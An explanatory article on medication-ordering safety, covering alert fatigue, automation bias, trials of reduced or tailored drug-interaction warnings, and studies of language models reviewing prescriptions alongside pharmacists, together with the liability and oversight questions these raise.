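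*Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains why the government guidance no longer recommends the limit. The limit did not reduce errors, and it led clinicians to work around it, for example by using a colleague's login or giving spoken orders. An order placed under someone else's name also makes it harder for a pharmacist to find the right person to question.

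Typing a patient's initials seems to prevent errors, but it takes time in every session. At about 90 events per 100,000 sessions, a 40% reduction would prevent one event in roughly 2,800 sessions. If typing took five seconds, that would be nearly four hours of clinicians' time per event prevented. By definition, clinicians had caught all of these errors within minutes, so typing is worthwhile mainly if it also prevents errors that nobody catches. It probably does, but the trial could measure only errors that clinicians caught.

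Some hospitals have tried changes that don't interrupt anyone. Newborns often share a temporary first name such as "Babygirl", so one neonatal intensive care unit began using names based on the mother's, such as "Wendysgirl". The odds of a wrong-patient order were 36% lower after the change than before it, according to Columbia University.

Other hospitals show the patient's photograph at the top of the record. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covered 2.6 million orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when a photograph was present. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of these errors at a children's hospital system. Neither study assigned photographs at random, and staff may be less likely to photograph patients who arrive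 in an emergency, when errors are also more common. Rzewnicki and colleagues did adjust for differences between patients, clinicians and settings. The revised government guidance strongly recommends photographs.

### Fewer and more specific warnings

Hospitals can also remove or refine existing warnings. One simple way is to correct the period over which the software checks for interactions. At University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, the software had warned about any interacting drug ordered within seven days before or after the new one, even if the earlier drug would have left the body long before. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024) reports that the hospital set suitable periods for selected common or important interactions. Warnings fell from 9.8 to 6.3 per 100 prescriptions, about 200 fewer a day, and the researchers found no loss of sensitivity.

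It is harder to tell whether doctors then pay more attention to the remaining warnings. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a 2022 review of 60 articles, found only nine studies that had changed something about the warnings and measured how doctors or pharmacists responded. Most reported a higher acceptance rate, the share of warnings that led someone to change or cancel the order. But the acceptance rate, like the override rate, depends on which warnings a hospital shows.

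Two before-and-after studies illustrate this. In one from the review, a hospital switched off interaction warnings of intermediate severity. The other, *Evaluation of context-specific alerts for potassium-increasing drug-drug interactions*, covered pairs of drugs that can raise blood potassium to a dangerous level. At first, the software labelled every such pair absolutely contraindicated. After the change, it did so only for patients at high risk. For others, it showed doctors either a recommendation to monitor potassium or no warning.

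The table converts the published figures to a scale of 100 warnings before each change, assuming that the periods were comparable.

| | Warnings after the change | Acceptance rate | Warnings accepted before | Warnings accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate warnings switched off | 23 | 2.1%, then 3.9% | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Potassium warnings matched to the patient | 7 | 5.7%, then 86.5% | 5.7 | 6.2 |

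In the first hospital, the acceptance rate nearly doubled while the number of accepted warnings fell by more than half. In the potassium study, the rate rose fifteenfold, but doctors accepted about as many warnings as before. Accepting a warning had also become easier, since ordering a blood test is less trouble than giving up a drug. The study's 93% reduction in interruptions is well worth having, but the figures don't show that doctors became more likely to heed a warning they would previously have ignored.

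The researchers in the potassium study found no significant difference in how often patients developed high potassium. They concluded that the change had preserved safety, but the study could have missed a difference if such cases were rare.

In *Negligible impact of highly patient-specific decision support for potassium-increasing drug-drug interactions*, Beeler, Eschmann and colleagues (2019) tested a similar approach to the same kind of interaction in a year-long randomized trial throughout a large academic hospital. The notices covered only serious interactions, displayed the patient's latest test results, appeared when the danger was increasing and disappeared when they no longer applied. Their effect was negligible, even though this design answers most of the complaints doctors make about warnings.

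Another randomized trial from the 2022 review tested primary care software that added test results to interaction warnings. Doctors accepted 16.4% of the warnings overall and were less likely to accept one that showed a dangerously high potassium level. Bell and colleagues list a trial of such context-enhanced warnings among the trials in which prescribing didn't improve.

Some changes seem to make doctors respond to warnings more often. In one before-and-after study from the 2022 review, a hospital adjusted the severity levels, appearance, timing and patient criteria of its interaction warnings. Doctors became four times as likely to accept a warning when prescribing (range 3.17 to 5.10). The number of warnings rose from 1,087 to 2,630 between two eight-month periods, so removing ignored warnings can't explain the result. But the study had no comparison group, and because the hospital made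 the changes together, nobody can tell which ones helped.

The best evidence for fewer warnings comes from a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, led by Amsterdam UMC and published in *The Lancet*. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) describes the trial. The researchers adapted the software to warn only about drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care, and the units switched to it in random order over a year. Among 9,887 patients, the rate of high-risk combinations given fell by 12% after adjustment (range 5% to 18%). Doctors also monitored patients better when they couldn't avoid a combination, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

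This trial measured which drugs patients received, so removing ignored warnings could not by itself have produced the improvement. But four of the nine units had no interaction warnings before the trial, and the new software added them. The 12% improvement therefore combines the effect of reducing warnings with the effect of introducing them, so a hospital that already shows hundreds of warnings a day can't assume it would benefit as much by cutting them.

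## When the automated advice is wrong or missing

The Dutch intensive care trial made warnings more specific, which should give doctors more reason to trust the software. But that trust can lead to errors when the software is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice (a commission error), such as when a doctor leaves out a drug the patient needs because of a false warning. It can also lead them to miss a problem because no warning appeared (an omission error). The UCSF nurse doubted the dose of 38½ tablets, but she gave them after the scanner raised no alarm.

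### Why doctors ignore warnings but trust their absence

Doctors who override nine warnings in ten can still trust the software too much when it gives no warning. In the earlier example of 10,000 orders, 100 of them dangerous, the software gave 1,080 warnings, and only 8.3% were right. It gave no warning for the other 8,920 orders, and only 10 of those were dangerous, so the absence of a warning was correct 99.9% of the time. A doctor who learns from experience will dismiss warnings and relax when there are none.

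The software contributed little to the 99.9%, because 99% of the orders were safe to begin with. A doctor can't easily see this from her own work, because dangerous orders that draw no warning look like any others, and most of them never injure anyone.

Both habits also save effort. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describe alert fatigue as partly a shift from deliberate decisions to rules of thumb. Automation bias fits the same description. A busy doctor can apply the rules "warnings here are usually wrong" and "the system would have told me" in the same minute.

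### An experiment with faulty warnings

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested for both kinds of error. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated ordering system. Each case gave a short history and a list of three or eight drugs to order. One drug on each list was clearly wrong for that patient, and the others were safe. A pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

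Each student handled three cases without warnings, three with correct warnings and three with faulty ones. The faulty software failed to warn about the dangerous drug and instead warned about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the warnings were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

| | No warnings | Correct warnings | Faulty warnings |
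|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe drug that the researchers were tracking | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students caught about half of the errors on their own, 92% with correct warnings and 22% with faulty ones. (The paper's summary understates the damage because it gives differences in percentage points as if they were percentages. In the simplest cases, it says faulty warnings increased missed errors by 33.3%, but a rise from 45.8% to 79.2% is an increase of 73%.)

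The students also ignored some correct warnings. When the software was correct, it had warned them about every error they missed. Some explained that the dose was the patient's usual one, which is similar to the reasons hospital doctors give.

These results allow a rough estimate of when incomplete software helps. If it flagged 60% of dangerous orders, students would catch about 64% of them, compared with 51% without software. If it flagged only about 41%, they would do no better than without it. But hospital doctors probably heed far fewer correct warnings than the students did. Suppose the software flagged 60% and doctors heeded half of those warnings but, like the students, caught only 22% of the errors that drew no warning. They would catch 39% of dangerous orders, fewer than the students caught unaided. Doctors who ignored many warnings and assumed that orders without one were safe could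 therefore do worse with the software than without it.

The rates in clinical practice could be quite different. The students had little experience, only seven had any training in electronic prescribing, and no patient depended on their answers. Experienced doctors would probably catch more errors without the software and need it less.

The planted errors also limit what the experiment can show. As in other such tests, errors were far more common than in ordinary work. The faulty software always paired a missing warning with a false one, so a student who expected one problem per list might have taken the false warning for that problem and stopped looking. If so, the 77.8% overstates the effect of a missing warning alone.

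Interruptions made no measurable difference, although most of the wrong-patient orders that Adelman's team asked about had followed an interruption. Lyell and colleagues suggest the screen helped because it still showed the half-finished order when students returned to it.

An experiment with radiologists suggests that experience gives only partial protection against wrong automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced ones, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Reading mammograms differs from prescribing, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, an error rate a hospital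 would be unlikely to accept from a real product.

More accurate software causes fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which people relied more heavily on highly accurate automation. They add that attempts to counter automation bias, including training and prompts to verify the advice, have had little success.

### Language models that review prescriptions

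Unlike conventional ordering software, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) can read the doctor's notes and explain in a sentence why it flagged a prescription. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* gives workload as one reason for interest in these models in China, where national standards require every prescription to be reviewed before dispensing and the daily total can run from hundreds to thousands.

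Liu, Ding and colleagues tested pharmacists and a language model, separately and together, in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (September 2026). Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 past outpatient prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked alone and the other saw the model's warnings. The model, Qwen3-14B, is small enough to run on the hospital's own server, and the software gave it each drug's package insert. Senior pharmacists judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

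| | Inappropriate prescriptions found | Appropriate prescriptions passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 of 62 (55%) | 142 of 151 (94%) | 82.6% |
| Model alone | 62 of 62 (100%) | 136 of 151 (90%) | 93.0% |
| Pharmacist with model | 61 of 62 (98%) | 146 of 151 (97%) | 97.2% |

The junior pharmacists dismissed 10 of the model's 15 false warnings and adopted the other 5. They also dismissed one correct warning. When senior pharmacists reviewed the disputed prescriptions again, they decided that three of the five adopted warnings had been right after all. By that count, the junior pharmacists corrected 10 of the model's 12 mistakes. The second review was not blinded, so the earlier results may have influenced the senior pharmacists.

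The study can't show whether pharmacists would notice an error that the model missed, because the model missed none. The published counts give some reason for concern. Pharmacists using the model were free to add problems of their own, but the model had already flagged all 66 prescriptions they objected to. Their average review time also fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12. In this sample, they were right to pass every unflagged prescription, but a pharmacist who had stopped reading them would have produced the same result. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may give unflagged prescriptions too little attention, and they recommend auditing those prescriptions regularly.

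The task also suited the model. In 51 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, the drug did not fit the recorded diagnosis, a mismatch that can often be identified from the package insert. The sample contained no dangerous drug interactions, and the model had no access to allergies, laboratory results or earlier prescriptions. It made false statements, including wrong dosing advice and invented interactions, for 42 of the 213 prescriptions without the package inserts and for 10 with them.

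Liu and colleagues calculate that in a clinic where only 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate, about 35% of the model's warnings would be right. Pharmacists might then dismiss the warnings out of habit, as doctors do with conventional ones.

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) used a harder test in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*. Six pharmacists from two hospitals reviewed invented patient cases from 16 specialties, with a median of 13 drug orders per patient. The 40 cases contained 91 errors adapted from real reports. Reviewers got credit for an error only if they identified the problem and proposed an acceptable remedy.

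Pharmacists working alone had an accuracy of 46%, the model alone 51%, and the two together 61%, though the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.38). Among errors that could have caused serious harm, the model alone caught 52%, and pharmacists using it caught 66%.

The pharmacists filtered out many of the model's false reports. Of the problems the model reported, 35% matched the experts' list, compared with 57% of those reported by pharmacists using it. But for wrong doses and schedules, pharmacists did worse with the model than without it (43% against 52%). Ong and colleagues note that the model had not been trained specifically on current dosing guidelines, and they compare the drop with a study in which wrong AI predictions misled radiologists. The drop may be due to automation bias, but they don't report how often pharmacists adopted a wrong dose from the model, and with six pharmacists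 it could be chance.

The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. Much more capable models have since replaced it, so the 51% is weak evidence of what a current model could do. How pharmacists respond to a wrong answer will still matter even if wrong answers become rarer.

### A checker in working clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a test of a language model in Nairobi, covering 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan primary and urgent care company. Penda had earlier built decision trees into its record system, but fixed rules could not handle the variety of situations its clinicians faced. The new tool, AI Consult, used a model from OpenAI, which also took part in the study. AI Consult reviewed the clinician's notes and decisions during the visit and interrupted only for serious concerns, to avoid alert fatigue.

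Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Treatment errors include more than drug errors, so the reduction in prescribing errors alone could be larger or smaller.

The study compared clinicians with and without the tool, so it doesn't show how well the model would have done alone or how often clinicians corrected it. But unlike a count of accepted warnings, it included errors that AI Consult hadn't flagged, because the reviewers looked for errors of all kinds. If clinicians had become careless about problems the tool missed, those errors would have counted against the tool. The net result was still an improvement, which is better evidence than the laboratory studies offer that the benefit outweighed any automation bias.

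An earlier system, which Amazon Pharmacy described in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, only turned doctors' prescriptions into directions for patients, such as "take one tablet by mouth twice a day", for pharmacy staff to check. During a trial in the working pharmacy, near misses in the directions fell by 33%. The system may well have made fewer mistakes than the process it replaced. But like retract-and-reorder counts, the near-miss count would also fall if staff trusted the generated text and caught fewer of its errors.

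### Asking an AI tool for the dose

Doctors also consult AI tools before they place an order, when a pharmacist has nothing to review yet. The company behind OpenEvidence, a search tool that answers medical questions and cites research, says almost two-thirds of American physicians actively use it. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues tested the tool's drug advice.

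In one case, Open Evidence recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug. In another, it answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarizing research that did not apply. *Limitations of Open Evidence* (2026), a notice on a Wisconsin library blog, points out that earlier studies largely overlooked mistakes in how the tool summarizes its sources. Such mistakes are easy to miss because the citation may lead to a genuine paper, and the doctor would have to open it to find out that it concerned different patients or a different question.

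These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. In another test, reported by Pharmacy Times (2026), Surbaugh and colleagues asked four AI tools about starting long-acting antipsychotic injections and handling missed doses. ChatGPT was 40% accurate. OpenEvidence was 95% accurate with one wrong answer, which implies only 20 questions, so its true accuracy on questions of this kind could be as low as about 75%. Most of the tools' mistakes were about missed doses, where the right answer can depend on how late the patient is.

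*Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports on research in which Doximity, a clinical AI company, found that general-purpose models made many dosing errors and that its own dose-checking tool did better. Doximity has a commercial interest in that result, so someone who sells neither product needs to confirm it.

These tests scored the tools' answers but didn't measure how often doctors would have acted on the wrong ones. Doctors are most likely to look up drugs they seldom prescribe, and they would have trouble noticing a wrong dose of an unfamiliar drug. The residents in Koppel's study had the same problem when they mistook the pharmacy's stock size for a normal dose. A pharmacist might still catch the wrong order later. Bergsbaken recommends using AI tools alongside other sources, which would help if doctors checked those sources even when the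 AI's answer looked right.

Evidence of injuries is scarce. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools* reviewed 1,733 papers on AI in pharmacy practice and found that 265 discussed risks to patients. Those papers described potential harms rather than actual injuries. Injuries may be rare, or nobody may have looked for them. As with older software, a person filling in an incident report may not know that a doctor got the dose from an AI tool.

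### Who is responsible for the final check?

If a pharmacist approves a prescription that an AI system has wrongly passed, the error is in one sense hers, since her job was to catch it. In October 2026, Mark DasGupta of the Pharmacists' Defence Association, a British body that represents and insures pharmacists, warned that they could become "liability sinks", people who take the blame for a system's errors although they have little power to prevent them. Bone (2026), in *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association*, reports that he saw this as a risk while regulation of AI is still in its early stages.

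The association has an interest in limiting its members' liability, but the research gives some support to its concern. The pharmacists in Liu's study had sole authority to decide, yet every objection they made began with a warning from the model. If the model had missed a dangerous dose and a pharmacist had approved it, the record would have shown her approval but not that the software had encouraged her to spend half as long on the prescription.

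There is also a reasonable case for holding the pharmacist responsible. She can look up the drug, question the doctor and refuse to dispense, and in the Chinese study she could do all three regardless of the model's output. If pharmacists were never responsible for errors that the software had passed, they would have less reason to check its work. A fairer test might be whether a careful pharmacist, with the same information and a realistic amount of time, would have caught the error. Under that test, the hospital would be responsible if it had set a pace that made checking impossible, and the software company would be responsible if its product had hidden the relevant facts.

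British rules don't yet settle the matter. In a government-commissioned report of September 10, 2026, the National Commission into the regulation of AI in healthcare said that health professionals need clarity about their responsibilities when they use AI (Bone, 2026, *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*). Professional bodies have tried to provide it through their own guidance. The Pharmacists' Defence Association issued guidance in August 2026, which Marshall (2026) describes in *PDA becomes latest pharmacy body to publish AI guidance* as the latest of several such documents. Marshall's (2026) editorial, *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies*, complains that *The Pharmaceutical Journal* had called for the same clarity more than 18 months before the commission did.

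### Keeping or removing human review

*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, an editorial from August 2026, accepts supervised use of AI in some settings but says that current evidence does not justify autonomous prescribing, because treatment also involves monitoring the patient, adjusting the dose and deciding when to stop the drug. It calls for keeping pharmacists in charge, testing at each hospital, and keeping records that make each recommendation traceable.

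The experiments offer some support for this view, since pharmacists and models did better together than either alone. Pharmacists removed many false objections, and on a ward they can ask about facts missing from the record. They may also know what the doctor intended, as the UCSF pharmacist did.

The same experiments provide an argument for less review. In both, the model alone scored higher than the pharmacist alone, though only slightly in the Singapore one. A second person's approval can also create false confidence if she seldom finds anything that the software missed. She might then do more good elsewhere, for example on ward rounds.

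The choice depends heavily on how many of the model's misses a pharmacist would catch. Suppose a pharmacy receives 20,000 prescriptions, 1,000 of them wrong. A model flags 950 of the wrong ones and a tenth of the others, which leaves 17,150 unflagged prescriptions, including 50 errors. At 1.12 minutes each, reviewing them all would take a pharmacist about 320 hours. That is about 12 hours per error caught if she found 55% of the errors, as Liu's pharmacists did unaided, and about 29 hours if she found only 22%, as Lyell's students did with faulty software.

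Even 29 hours could be worthwhile if the errors were often dangerous. But a hospital could probably do better by having pharmacists review every prescription for high-risk drugs or patients, plus a random sample of the other unflagged prescriptions. The sample would also show how many errors the model was missing. Alternatively, pharmacists could record their own opinions before seeing the model's output, which would keep the checks more independent but give up much of the time saved.

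Some drugs already reach patients without one of the usual human checks. American hospitals commonly approve some orders automatically, without a pharmacist's review, although a doctor has still written each one. Utah went further in January 2026, announcing a pilot program in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews certain prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the system could renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's approval. The program excluded injections and drugs for pain or attention deficit disorder.

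A renewal is a much narrower decision than a new prescription, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and dose. The main danger is continuing a drug the patient should have stopped, or a dose that has become too high because the patient's kidney function has worsened. A pharmacist still dispenses the drug and may catch such an error, but may not have the patient's latest test results. A fair comparison with doctors must measure how often they catch these problems when they renew prescriptions themselves, since a doctor working through a long list of routine requests may approve them with little thought.
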